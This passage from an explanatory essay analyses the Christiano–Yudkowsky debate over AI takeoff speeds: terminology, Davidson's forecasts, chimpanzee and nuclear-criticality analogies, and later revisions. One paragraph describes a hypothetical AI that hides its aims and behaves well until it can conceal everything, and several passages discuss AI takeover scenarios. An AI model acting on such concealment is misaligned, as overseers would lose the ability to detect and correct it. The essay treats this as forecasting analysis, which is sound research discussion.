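| "Months-long", "years-long" | Give a rough quantity | Need a stated start and end |

"Soft" also has an older meaning, a takeoff that lasts years or decades, so using it for a smooth but brief takeoff will confuse readers who learned that meaning.

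"Smooth" is now also associated with recent AI research showing that test scores often improve predictably as developers train larger models with more computing power. One commenter warned that people treat these smooth curves as support for Christiano, although they don't show where on the curve AI will start to transform the economy. If developers improve their systems faster than businesses can adopt them, each model may be obsolete before it has replaced much human work. Test scores would then rise smoothly while the economic effect stayed small until a very powerful system arrived, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects.

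Even "continuous" is imprecise. A system that rewrites its own code over a weekend may improve in thousands of small steps. Another commenter observed that this would be continuous for the AI but abrupt for everyone else. That commenter preferred to ask whether progress happens in the wider economy or inside a closed process of self-improvement, and suggested calling these "external" and "internal". Raemon thought these names were too tied to particular mechanisms, which might not turn out to be decisive.

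Someone proposed the terms "economic" and "atomic" to name the takeoffs that Christiano and Yudkowsky each expect. In an economic takeoff, AI brings rapid growth before it can seize control. In an atomic one, it first does something physically drastic, such as releasing a super-virus or destroying all the advanced chips it doesn't control. The proposer thought that Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect an atomic takeoff eventually but disagree about whether an economic one will precede it, with Christiano answering "probably yes" and Yudkowsky "maybe". This describes their dispute better than adjectives about speed do.

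Another participant preferred to replace the whole contrast with "concentrated" and "distributed". People often say the speed of takeoff matters because a fast one would put a single company or country in control, so one might as well ask about that directly. Hanson and Yudkowsky had also argued mostly about that question in 2008. But either kind of takeoff could be gradual or over in months, so these words would add a question without removing the others.

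Each pair of adjectives also sorts every possible future into only two groups. One commenter complained that "slow" may mean more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The commenter instead named a start and an end and estimated the time between them. One such interval begins when senior officials realise that AGI is coming and ends when a group of AI systems could take over the world if they wanted to. Governments could take drastic action during this interval, so they would learn more from an estimate of its length than from the word "slow".

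Someone else suggested writing down three numbers: the years until AI transforms the world, the further years until AGI, and the further years until AI is superhuman. In mid-2024 the proposer's numbers were 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and a researcher friend's were roughly 4, 2 and 0.1. With the same predictions, which of them expects the faster takeoff depends on when takeoff begins. If it begins with transformative AI, the proposer does, at 1.5 years against 2.1. If it begins with AGI, the friend does, at about five weeks against six months.

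### How the choice of endpoints changes a forecast

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy shows the same effect in a much more detailed forecast. Davidson estimates the length of takeoff in years rather than calling it "slow" or "fast". He defines takeoff as starting when AI could readily automate 20% of the thinking work in the world economy, weighted by its economic value in 2020, and ending when AI could readily automate all of it. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority.

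He estimates that AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. The world produces around $100 trillion a year, about half of that pays for human labour, and 20% of that half is $10 trillion. He concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary threshold. One isolated success, such as automated driving, might be enough to cross a 5% threshold, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

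Davidson also gives estimates for the narrower set of tasks involved in AI software and hardware research. His probabilities assume that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Chance that going from 20% to 100% takes | Tasks in the whole economy | AI research tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

The median is three years for the whole economy and five for AI research. The period for AI research is longer because Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than most other work, so the measured period starts earlier. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's thinking work, it can already do more than a fifth of AI research, and progress is already speeding up. The economy-wide measure therefore leaves out some of the earlier, slower progress.

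Changing the definition of takeoff can shift a forecast as much as a large change in beliefs about AI. Davidson's median estimate was that training AGI would take 10^36 operations with 2020 methods, and he put the probability of an economy-wide takeoff in under a year at about 25%. If his estimate had been 10^31 operations, a hundred-thousandth as many, that probability would have been about 40%. Counting only research tasks lowers it from 25% to 10% without any change in what he believes about AI.

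Bostrom's endpoints would give a different length for takeoff. Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year, mainly because AGI would multiply the effort going into AI software at least tenfold. Takeoff would be longer if it were measured by how much work AI was actually doing. If AI did what people intended, he thought it would probably take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, because businesses adopt new technology slowly, workers would resist, and governments would hesitate to hand over important decisions.

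One forecaster with one set of beliefs can therefore say that takeoff will take less than a year, three years, five years or ten. Conversely, if one person says "three years" about the whole economy and another says the same about AI research, they appear to agree, but the second expects events to move faster than Davidson does.

Davidson puts about 15% on a takeoff of under a year, even if progress contains no jumps. Such a takeoff would be gradual only in the sense of being continuous, and Scott Alexander compares it to the steep face of Mount Everest.

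### Has usage changed?

Writers still use "slow" and "fast" despite this objection. In a recent post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra contrasts the two kinds of takeoff, but puts "slow" in quotation marks and explains that it means an unrecognisable, science-fiction world within years of science being automated. Writers who know the problem now tend to add a definition or a number of years, which helps their own readers but not people who hear the phrase second-hand without that explanation.

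People also still use conflicting definitions of takeoff. In a recent forum discussion, one participant said that takeoff in Christiano's sense had not begun, because AI had yet to make any discernible difference to world output. Another thought it had begun, because AI was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. The first replied that if so, Christiano would call this takeoff "fast", since AI was becoming very powerful in a world it had not yet transformed. They didn't disagree about what AI had done so far, only about whether to call it takeoff. Even if they stopped using the word, they would still have to answer whether world output will surge before the decisive systems arrive.

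## Yudkowsky's view: a threshold, then an abrupt change

Yudkowsky expects the world economy to look ordinary until the world ends. In his September 2021 commentary on Christiano's essay, he wrote that his main forecast was growth of about 5% a year until everyone drops dead within seconds and an AI turns the world into paperclips (the stock example of an AI pursuing a goal no human would have chosen). He rejected the essay's portrayal of people like him as expecting growth to leap from 3% to 3,000% a year, because he thinks nobody would live through a year of 3,000% growth. If an AI taking the solar system apart in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling of output, he is happy to predict that no four-year doubling will come before it.

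Part of Yudkowsky's case is that regulation will keep weaker AI from speeding up the economy much. When he and Christiano talked again on 21 September, he agreed with Ajeya Cotra's recollection that he had allowed anything from two hours to a couple of years for the step from subhuman to superhuman AI. Christiano also expects it to take roughly a couple of years. They disagree more about what AI will be able to do before that step, and how much it will have changed the world by then.

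### Precursors that have little effect

Christiano argued that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky thinks this reasoning fails for many inventions, because a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have less than 10% of the impact. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. An hour before physicists at the University of Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their pile of uranium and graphite was almost self-sustaining, but it produced no useful power.

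He adds that a small gain in ability can completely change what it makes sense for an AI to do. Suppose an AI wants something its operators would forbid. If it can hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions, its best plan is to behave well and wait to act until it can hide everything. The operators would see a well-behaved system right up to that point, even if its skill at concealment had grown smoothly.

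Scott Alexander illustrates this with numbers in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In his example, an AI's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about a better test score. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Historians who later found the right measure would see the same rate of progress throughout.

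Yudkowsky made the same point about real test scores. He argued that the important thresholds lie at unknown points on the smooth curves, and that we might know where if we had watched AI develop on several other planets. Christiano replied that if test scores were too remote from what matters, Yudkowsky could choose another measure, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and Christiano would predict gradual change in that too. He was sceptical that there would be a jump that didn't show up in any quantity people could name beforehand.

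Christiano also disputed the examples. The Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was an industry in which many people were making improvements. He accepted that the atomic bomb was closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind than almost any other invention. But the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He thought that with a few more years and a few tens of billions more, the bomb became a significant but not insane improvement in destruction per dollar.

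Readers of the debate used steam engines as an analogy. One compared Yudkowsky's idea of AGI to a locomotive with a missing valve. It moves only as fast as people can push it, perhaps 1 km/h, until someone fits the valve and it accelerates to 100 km/h, without ever settling at a speed in between. Another pointed out that real steam engines began as inefficient pumps that couldn't have moved their own weight, and took many decades to become locomotives. But the damage a first version can do depends on the technology. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that the first nuclear bombs were also poor compared with later ones.

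These examples show different kinds of abruptness. The Flyer crossed a technological threshold, since it flew and its predecessors didn't, but its effects on the world built up over decades. The AI that learns to hide its actions improves gradually, but its effects are abrupt. Yudkowsky's argument depends on abrupt effects, so the concealment example supports his view better than the Flyer. Together, the examples show that Christiano's inference has exceptions, but they don't show that AI will be one.

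Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Yudkowsky complained that the essay treated smooth change as the default and then only showed that each argument against it might fail. He asked how people would react to an essay that did the same with fast takeoff as the default. Christiano thought his default was justified because he and others had looked at all the technologies they could find, and almost none had developed as Yudkowsky expects AI to. That record is a reasonable place to start, but people made nearly all the improvements in it, and Yudkowsky's remaining arguments are largely about what happens when intelligence itself is being improved.

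### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite example is the human brain. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what he calls our "brain tech", but far less than 10% of our effect on the planet. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping flint and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear power stations. Natural selection had time to add only a modest number of genes. He infers that a small change to a mind can sometimes open up a huge range of subjects at once.

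*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* scales the evolutionary gap between chimpanzees and humans to the history of AI. About seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history, from the mid-1950s to 2022, is about one year. If a chimpanzee-level AI couldn't double world output, a one-year gap between it and human-level AI would make takeoff "fast". Alexander calls the comparison very forced, and the result depends heavily on where each history starts.

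Christiano again replies that developers are trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees good at science. Yudkowsky grants that this should change the shape of the curve somewhat, but denies that it removes the jump. He argues that human evolution shows that compact, very general thinking machinery exists, and that AI developers could come across it whatever they are aiming at. For Christiano to be right, he says, developers must first find something general enough to double the economy in four years but not general enough to build much better AI, and then those four years must pass without anyone finding the more general thing.

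On 21 September, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about what had changed in the brain. Christiano thought that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons. He had extrapolated from the relation between brain size and intelligence among people, and estimated that a chimpanzee would be about four standard deviations below the human average, at an IQ of around 40. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly wrong. He said that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, not scaled-down ones. He also argued that if size were enough, elephants would be the intelligent species, since their brains are three or four times as heavy as ours. He concluded that our ancestors must have had better algorithms, which made extra brain tissue worth having.

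Cotra pointed out that this argument shows that brains improved in design somewhere between the dinosaurs and us, but not that they did so between chimpanzees and us. Christiano added that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever animals, and that brains had been growing unusually fast in both primates and birds long before humans appeared. Yudkowsky accepted that his view didn't require a major new algorithm after humans split from chimpanzees. He expected about 95% of the relevant improvements to have been present in their common ancestor.

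The example therefore supports abrupt effects better than it supports abrupt changes in technology. If the common ancestor had nearly all the machinery, then small final changes enormously increased our influence on the world. But the same history gives little reason to expect one brilliant idea to turn useless AI into AGI.

Christiano thinks that even the growth in reach came with some warning. Culture lets people pass on discoveries far faster than genes can, and he thinks it overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast. In his view, an observer tracking the acceleration hundreds of thousands of years ago could have seen that something extraordinary was under way. Yudkowsky suspects that this is hindsight. He imagines a gradualist of 20,000 years ago remarking that hominids can still eat only what their niche provides, and that their handaxes don't compare with a wasp's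 sting.

Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. It is a single case, and evolution works very differently from an AI company. The comparison does show that such a jump is possible, but Christiano never denied that.

### The critical point in self-improvement

Years before this debate, Yudkowsky had argued with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computer chips to keep improving at the familiar pace even after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine researchers who think a million times faster than people, and so get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. If they made as much progress per year of thought as humans do, they would design the next generation of chips in 47 seconds instead of eighteen months. Factories and experiments would slow them down a great deal, but the old trend depended on human researchers, so there is no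 reason to expect it to continue once those researchers are replaced.

Christiano agrees that this will lead to runaway growth, but only after a period in which AI is mediocre at improving itself. Yudkowsky responded with an analogy from nuclear physics. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms, escape or be lost in the surrounding material. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If *k* is below 1, one starting neutron leads to an expected total of

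1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

At *k* = 0.999 the total is 1,000 and the reaction dies out, while at *k* = 1.001 the total grows without limit. Adding a little more uranium could raise *k* from the first value to the second without changing how any single atom behaves.

| *k* | Expected neutrons after 10 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | Total over all generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
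| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | 1.01 | 2.7 | about 22,000 | no limit |

So a smooth change in a cause can produce two very different outcomes, as Yudkowsky says, but the difference takes many generations to become large. After ten generations the two reactions are almost the same, and at *k* = 1.001 the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. In uranium, 693 generations pass in a fraction of a second. If each generation were a new AI system that took three months to build, they would take 173 years. For AI to take off suddenly, either the generations must be very short or *k* must rise well above 1.

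The formula also describes progress before the critical point. Suppose each improvement to AI quickly leads the AI to make *k* more, on average. At *k* = 0.5, the field gets two improvements in total for each one that people make. If *k* then rises by 0.1 a year, the total rises to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 in the next four years. In the fifth year, *k* reaches 1 and the total has no limit. This is the same hyperbola as Christiano's, with several years of obvious acceleration before the threshold. A critical point therefore supports Yudkowsky's view only if new systems raise *k* in big steps, say from 0.2 to 1.2.

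On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes the gradual alternative as a rise in AI's share of research work. Coding assistants might do 1% of the work of making a new AI, and later systems 2%, 5% or 50%, until an AGI does all of it. If AI did its share instantly, research would run 1.01 times as fast at 1% and twice as fast at 50%. Yudkowsky could answer that no AI will be able to do two thirds of groundbreaking research, because any mind capable of that could do the whole job. Alexander thinks this is wrong, since in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some of the problems.

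Alexander also doubts that the nuclear analogy fits AI research at all. A chain reaction can die out because neutrons disappear, but discoveries aren't lost in this way. On this reasoning, any AI that can consistently improve itself is already "critical". He imagines that Elon Musk becomes immortal, replaces his brain with a computer he can edit, and retires to work on it. After a year, Musk finds a way to raise his IQ by one point. The next discovery might take longer, because he has used up the easiest one, or less time, because he is now slightly cleverer.

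There is still a threshold after this objection, but nothing dramatic happens near it. Suppose Musk's first discovery takes a year. If each later discovery takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, he can make an unlimited number of them within ten years. If each takes 1.1 times as long, he makes his tenth after 16 years and his hundredth after about 138,000. The dividing line is a ratio of exactly 1. But the first ten discoveries take 9.96 years with a ratio of 0.999 and 10.05 years with a ratio of 1.001, a difference too small for an observer to tell which side of the line he is on.

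Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's case makes more sense without criticality. An AI as clever as Musk wouldn't have to wait years for its first discovery, because its developers could soon run it on more hardware with slightly better algorithms. The resulting AI, now much cleverer, might do in days what would take people decades. This route to rapid progress is plausible, but it relies on large gains from hardware and human work at just the right moment. Alexander adds that Yudkowsky also needs AI to help a little at first, then bring no further help for a long time as it improves, until superintelligence arrives. Alexander saw no particular evidence for such a specific prediction.

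One reader of Christiano's essay suggested that the skill of knowing how to learn might appear all at once. If copies of the reader's mind at age 12 studied the whole internet for 1,000 years, they would probably produce nothing of value, because they couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones or organise their work. Copies made at age 19 might have a chance of producing something extremely useful. The reader found it plausible, though far from certain, that there is a jump somewhere in between.

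Cotra got closest to stating what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about here. The question is how long a given AI, working alone, would need to improve itself into a superintelligence. For GPT-3, the language model of the day, all three thought the answer was effectively never. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expects the time to be short when it first becomes finite, while Christiano expects it to start long and then shrink. Christiano thought this was probably the main disagreement, and guessed that the time would halve about once a year.

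At that rate, getting from a system that needs two years to one that needs two hours would take about 13 years, since two years is about 8,800 times as long as two hours. The two-year system would have finished its work 11 years before anyone built the faster one. Yudkowsky agrees that the two-year system would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years earlier. For the two-hour system to finish first, the time needed would have to halve at least about every eight weeks.

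Christiano described one abrupt scenario that he considered coherent but unlikely. AI research doubles AI's output once a year for several years, with almost no effect on the physical economy. Then AI takes over the research, and the doublings take six months, three months and so on. The change would look very sudden from outside the laboratories, even though the technology never jumps. Yudkowsky's argument from self-improvement goes further, because he expects the pace of technological progress itself to jump when AI takes over the research.

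### A path few people are funding

Christiano relies on competition to fill in the steps before any decisive system. The day after their first conversation, Yudkowsky said he found this the part of the essay least like the real world. He borrowed an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who says that innovators need to believe in secrets, things that people could discover but few yet know. Christiano's picture seems to rule out one kind of secret, a path to AGI on which someone spends $1 billion before anyone else has spent $100 million.

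Yudkowsky thinks that important inventions often come from a neglected part of a large field. Plenty of people were spending money on vehicles when the Wrights built the Flyer, and armies were spending far more on weapons than on the first atomic pile. Similarly, companies could invest a trillion dollars in AI, and the decisive system could still be a strange prototype outside the main investment. He cited the small DeepMind team behind AlphaGo as a recent case. He conceded that AGI might instead come from further work on something that had already made people rich, or even from the area attracting the most investment, but he objected that Christiano treated this as the normal case.

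Christiano distinguished innovations from industries. An innovation can appear suddenly when few people are working on something, but it usually starts out worse than what people already use. In an important field, others notice it and invest while it is still catching up, so an observer can plot the progress of both the innovation and the existing technology and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He thought deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, was already a typical industry, in which each new idea mattered less as spending grew.

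One critic replied that this depends on how one defines the field. Flight was a fairly crowded field in 1903, counting balloons and airships, but heavier-than-air flight wasn't. After any surprise, a gradualist could say that the new technology had been an uncrowded field of its own. Christiano answered with a more specific claim. He would be surprised if a neglected technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at any task people care about a lot, even one as broad as making money. He said that this happens sometimes but accounts for a small share of progress. He put the chance of the kind of world Yudkowsky imagines at perhaps 10–20%, compared with his 30% for failing the four-year criterion.

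Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares had earlier made the point without the word "discontinuity", which he thought people used to misdescribe his view. He expected different teams to build AI in different ways, with each system improving along its own curve. Some curves would be very steep when a system first started to work, as Google's must have been when its search engine went from not working to working a little. Soares expected the decisive improvement to come from a new system on a steeper curve, while existing systems kept improving along theirs. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that one system doing much better than its predecessor was exactly what she meant by a discontinuity.

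Of Yudkowsky's arguments, this one most directly supports an abrupt change in the technology, because it implies that the best available system would suddenly be much better than the last. Whether the effects would also be abrupt depends on how much work it takes to turn a prototype into something that can act on the world. That work takes years for ordinary products, but a system that could act without customers or permits might need much less of it.

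Spending is some evidence about which view is right. Yudkowsky said that once single AGI projects cost more than $50 billion, observers should start to weakly suspect that Christiano's view was better. Christiano estimated that the whole effort, including chips and data centres, would cost about $10 trillion. Yudkowsky thought spending on that scale would be perhaps twenty times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. Such spending wouldn't refute Yudkowsky's view, though, because the decisive system could still come from somewhere else.

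### What he has kept and changed since 2021

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book's online supplement has a page titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, and their answer is "Probably". They repeat the arguments from neutrons, chimpanzees and feedback loops. They accept that AI has improved smoothly by some measures, including the length of task it can complete, but say this is little comfort when nobody knows where the thresholds are.

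Yudkowsky's account of the human brain has moved towards Christiano's. In 2021 he thought it would be very odd if our advantage over chimpanzees came mainly from brain size, and said that intelligence would be less frightening if more of the same brought predictably more of the same returns. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the human brain as a slightly upgraded version of the same hardware, three or four times the size, which grew by small steps. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares still think that these steps crossed a threshold, but their argument no longer relies on a special algorithm.

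The supplement is also less definite about what AI lacks. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected that GPT-style systems would need at least one major change of architecture before they really understood what was going on, while Christiano thought that larger models with modest adjustments would be enough. The supplement allows for both possibilities. AI might need a model three or four times larger, better long-term memory, or an entirely new design that takes a decade to develop.

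The book also allows for more profit along the way than Yudkowsky did in 2021, when he said his model came close to ruling out AI revenues in the trillions before the end. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes the book's image of AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark and earning five times as much at every rung except the top one. The ladder doesn't contradict his forecast of ordinary growth. A company whose income rises from $10 billion to $250 billion in two rungs still earns only about a quarter of 1% of what the world produces in a year.

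Yudkowsky has hardly changed his view of how much takeoff speed matters. He told Christiano several times in 2021 that even if AI made people rich for a few years first, everyone would still die. *If Anyone Builds It* makes this point an explicit part of its case. Yudkowsky and Soares think it fairly likely that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence at unprecedented speed, but they say their conclusion requires only that AI keeps getting better until it surpasses us. They treat a possible threshold mainly as a reason to act early, noting that our ancestors took millions of years to get "halfway to the moon" and two days to finish the journey.

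## What remains when "slow" and "fast" are banned

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on much of what they seem to dispute when they use the words "slow" and "fast". The table below applies Chalmers's elimination test by restating seven claims about takeoff without those words. Christiano's and Yudkowsky's positions on the claims come mainly from Christiano's 2018 essay and their conversations in September 2021.

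| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will matter less than alarmed researchers think | No | No | Verbal: only the word "slow" suggests one |
| Takeoff will last decades | No, a few years | No, hours to a couple of years | Verbal, for the same reason |
| There will be an intelligence explosion | Very likely | Probably | None |
| Weaker systems will exist before the decisive one | Yes | Yes, if only by hours | None |
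| Those weaker systems will have nearly as much impact | Yes | No | Real |
| World output will double over four years before it first doubles in one | Probably | No | Real |
| AI will take years, not days, to go from mediocre to great at improving itself | Yes | No, perhaps a month or an hour | Real |

### Claims the two men share

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky thinks that AI will matter little or that takeoff will last decades. They seem to disagree on these points only because of how people interpret "slow takeoff". Someone misled by the phrase into expecting takeoff to last decades would really disagree with Yudkowsky, but Christiano would take Yudkowsky's side. Their dispute over the slogan "slower takeoff means faster progress" is also partly about words, since Christiano counts back from superintelligence and Yudkowsky counts forward from today.

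Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect weaker systems to come before the decisive one. In their published commentary, Yudkowsky guaranteed that people would always be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. He thought this agreement mattered very little, because a slightly worse AI might exist without its results persuading a company's board to spend $100 million on a bigger version. He compared this to the attacks of 11 September 2001. It wouldn't surprise him if someone had earlier flown a small plane into a building and killed fewer people, but the world plainly didn't react in proportion to any such event.

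Yudkowsky also found it very plausible that the first AI able to learn almost anything would be weaker than a human, as Christiano had argued, but he denied that this guaranteed a long wait. Someone might give the new system a hundred times more computing power, and Christiano's argument didn't show that it would then need another five years to become dangerous.

### Claims they dispute

The two men disagree about how much the weaker systems will be able to do. Yudkowsky had criticised the essay for assuming that a precursor with 95% of the technology would have a similar share of the impact. Christiano replied that he had no strong view about shares of technology, and that he meant that whatever the world-ending system does, earlier systems could already do practically the same thing. Yudkowsky disagreed with that too. He expected the decisive AI to improve itself and then invent molecular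 machines, and he didn't believe that an AI from six months earlier would get 95% of the way.

The word "impact" can also mislead, because Yudkowsky accepts that precursors may be profitable. He imagined a company that sells superhuman translation for the last six months and makes a lot of money without doubling world output. The dispute is about whether these weaker systems will transform the world.

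The four-year doubling is the clearest case of a real disagreement. Both men understand the sentence the same way, including the odd provision that AI output still counts if the AIs have killed everyone, but they give opposite answers. Yudkowsky called his "massively overdetermined", meaning that he has several reasons for it, each sufficient on its own.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* separates Yudkowsky's objections that depend on circumstances from his more fundamental one. Regulation, or AI systems that hide their abilities, could keep world output on its old path even if the technology improved as smoothly as Christiano expects. The more fundamental objection is that the technology itself will improve in a sudden jump. Someone who accepted only the point about regulation would agree with Yudkowsky about the economy but still expect the technology to improve smoothly,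 as Christiano does.

The opposite combination is possible too. Yudkowsky sketched a future that counts as a "slow" takeoff by Christiano's criterion. In it, a group uses advanced chatbots on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians in a few developed countries to open their borders and allow more housing. World output doubles over the four years it takes to develop real AGI, and the AGI then ends the world.

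Yudkowsky based his estimate for AI self-improvement on human history. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is very short by evolutionary standards. He translated this into a gap of a month, or possibly an hour, between AI that is mediocre at improving itself and AI that is great at it. The translation is loose, since 10,000 years becomes half a day on Scott Alexander's scale, where seven million years of evolution match about one year of AI research. Christiano expects the same step to take years.

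### Other words that caused trouble

Christiano and Yudkowsky misunderstood each other even when neither used "slow" or "fast". Yudkowsky asked what would follow if the AI field began to feel crazy in 2025 and the world ended less than four years later, before output had doubled. Christiano said they would have to be careful about what "crazy" meant. Yudkowsky was imagining people who looked around nervously and privately wondered whether he had been right. Christiano was imagining Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, a massive expansion of chip manufacturing, and investors putting a significant fraction of world output into AI. Once they had explained this, they disagreed about how much money people would spend before the world ended.

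They had similar trouble with the idea of AI making people "twice as good" at AI research. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if a simple program laid out a better chip, and researchers with that chip could write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said it would count only if the whole field achieved twice as much, after allowing for every bottleneck. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, might then prevent the condition from ever being met. Christiano agreed, and said that in that case his prediction would have been wrong.

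Yudkowsky and Christiano made less headway with "the rate of AI progress". Yudkowsky doubted anyone could measure it and asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting to know but not obviously relevant to anything important. Christiano said that if someone rejects the idea of a rate of progress, it is hard to explain what automating progress would mean.

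Christiano could name several measurements, so this isn't quite a case where Chalmers's test fails for lack of other words. But the two men had no agreed way to combine those measurements into one that mattered to both, which made some of their disagreement hard to state in terms both would accept.

### One label for very different worlds

The four-year criterion is clear, but "fast" covers both near misses, in which everyone would have noticed the boom, and sudden catastrophes after years of ordinary growth.

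Christiano's own probabilities show how much the label hides.

| Occasion | "Fast" by the four-year criterion | A sudden leap |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on the historical precedents for his criterion | About 30% | 10–20% |
| Scott Alexander's account, April 2022 | About a third | No figure |
| Later reply about how AI would show up in world output | 40–50% | Under 10% |

Christiano, the leading gradualist, gave a "fast" takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Alexander hadn't realised the figure was so high until the two spoke. He reported it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, and remarked that being the gradualist in this debate was relative.

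Christiano gave the highest figure in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, which argues that AI could develop steadily and still have no major effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it. He said his probability for a "fast" takeoff had risen to 40–50%, but almost all of it was on scenarios quite close to the boundary between slow and fast. His probability for a sudden leap had kept falling and was below 10%, depending on the exact definition.

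Christiano moved away from Yudkowsky on the question of a sudden leap, although his figures for "fast" takeoff alone would suggest the opposite. We can estimate the size of the shift because a world with a sudden leap also fails the four-year criterion, and so counts as "fast". Milder kinds of "fast" takeoff at first accounted for 10 to 20 percentage points of his 30%, and later for at least 30 points. The comparison is rough because he described the sudden world a little differently each time.

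The word "output" is itself ambiguous for worlds near the boundary. Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be "fast" on some measures of output and plausible that it would be "slow" on others, depending mainly on how one valued AI research against other mental work. He thought a "fast" takeoff fairly unlikely if what happens on Earth is valued by what it will eventually be worth. Two economists could therefore agree about everything AI had done and still argue about whether output had doubled. They could end this verbal dispute by giving each measure its own name.

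### Other attempts to state the disagreement

Readers of Christiano's essay soon tried to state the crux without mentioning speed. One of them, who often had to summarise the position of Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in 2018 that the dispute with Christiano was less about months versus years than people assumed, and more about whether AGI would be preceded by systems nearly as good at everything that matters strategically. The dispute with Hanson might instead be about whether AGI would be a distinct piece of software that somebody invents at a particular time and place.

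The same commenter usually described the institute's view as a prediction that AGI would destroy or save the world within five years of being developed. In that discussion, Christiano said he expected months rather than years between AI that is better than humans at everything and the *singularity*, the point at which growth becomes explosive. Christiano, who held the "slow" view, gave the shorter estimate, but the two are compatible because their intervals have different endpoints. He doubted that his interval mattered for safety, because he expected people to be dead before it started if nobody had solved alignment.

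The 2018 restatement therefore identifies the dispute better than any length of time does, though "strategically" also needs explaining. The commenter proposed two thresholds that would be more useful than Bostrom's "human level" and "superintelligence". An AI crosses the first when it can match an average human engineer in at least one messy, real-world scientific field, and the second when it is strong enough to stop anyone else from deploying a rival.

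Another commenter wanted to ask how big a lead one team needs to gain a decisive advantage over the rest, and how long people have to solve the hard problems of alignment. The commenter would measure each in calendar time and in doublings of the economy, which diverge sharply once growth speeds up.

| Time for the economy to double | Doublings in a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 0.02 |
| 4 years | 0.125 |
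| 1 year | 0.5 |
| 3 months | 2 |

Someone may expect a takeoff that is short in calendar time but long in economic doublings. The commenter's example was a person who thinks that growth will accelerate but that AI will be fairly easy to control. This person would expect events to move quickly by the calendar, but the economy to double many times before the hard problems had to be solved. Someone replied that they agreed with the distinction, and added that even the question about alignment is several questions, since the time available depends on which event it is measured from and which task has to be finished.

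A later proposal compares AI's progress with that of the people around it. People can use AI systems, learn from them and study how they work, so human abilities may rise along with the machines'. If they rise nearly as fast, a transition that looks very fast in calendar time might feel manageable to those living through it, and the main worry would be the size of the largest single jump. If people can't keep up, calendar speed matters much more. The proposal makes explicit an assumption about human progress that the four-year criterion leaves aside, but relative progress would be hard to measure.

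The suggested question of whether an "economic" takeoff will come before an "atomic" one has an advantage over all of these. It concerns only the order of two events, so answering it requires no four-year threshold or estimate of how long anything takes. Its proposer attributed a "maybe" to Yudkowsky, which seems too generous to his position in 2021, when his main forecast included no economic takeoff. But the "maybe" fairly reflects that he was disputing Christiano's confidence as well as defending his own forecast.

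### Why they struggled to find a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about facts, so their dispute isn't wholly verbal and observation could settle it. But most of the observations that would show who is right come late. Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. For the next few years, both would predict much the same thing by extending current trends.

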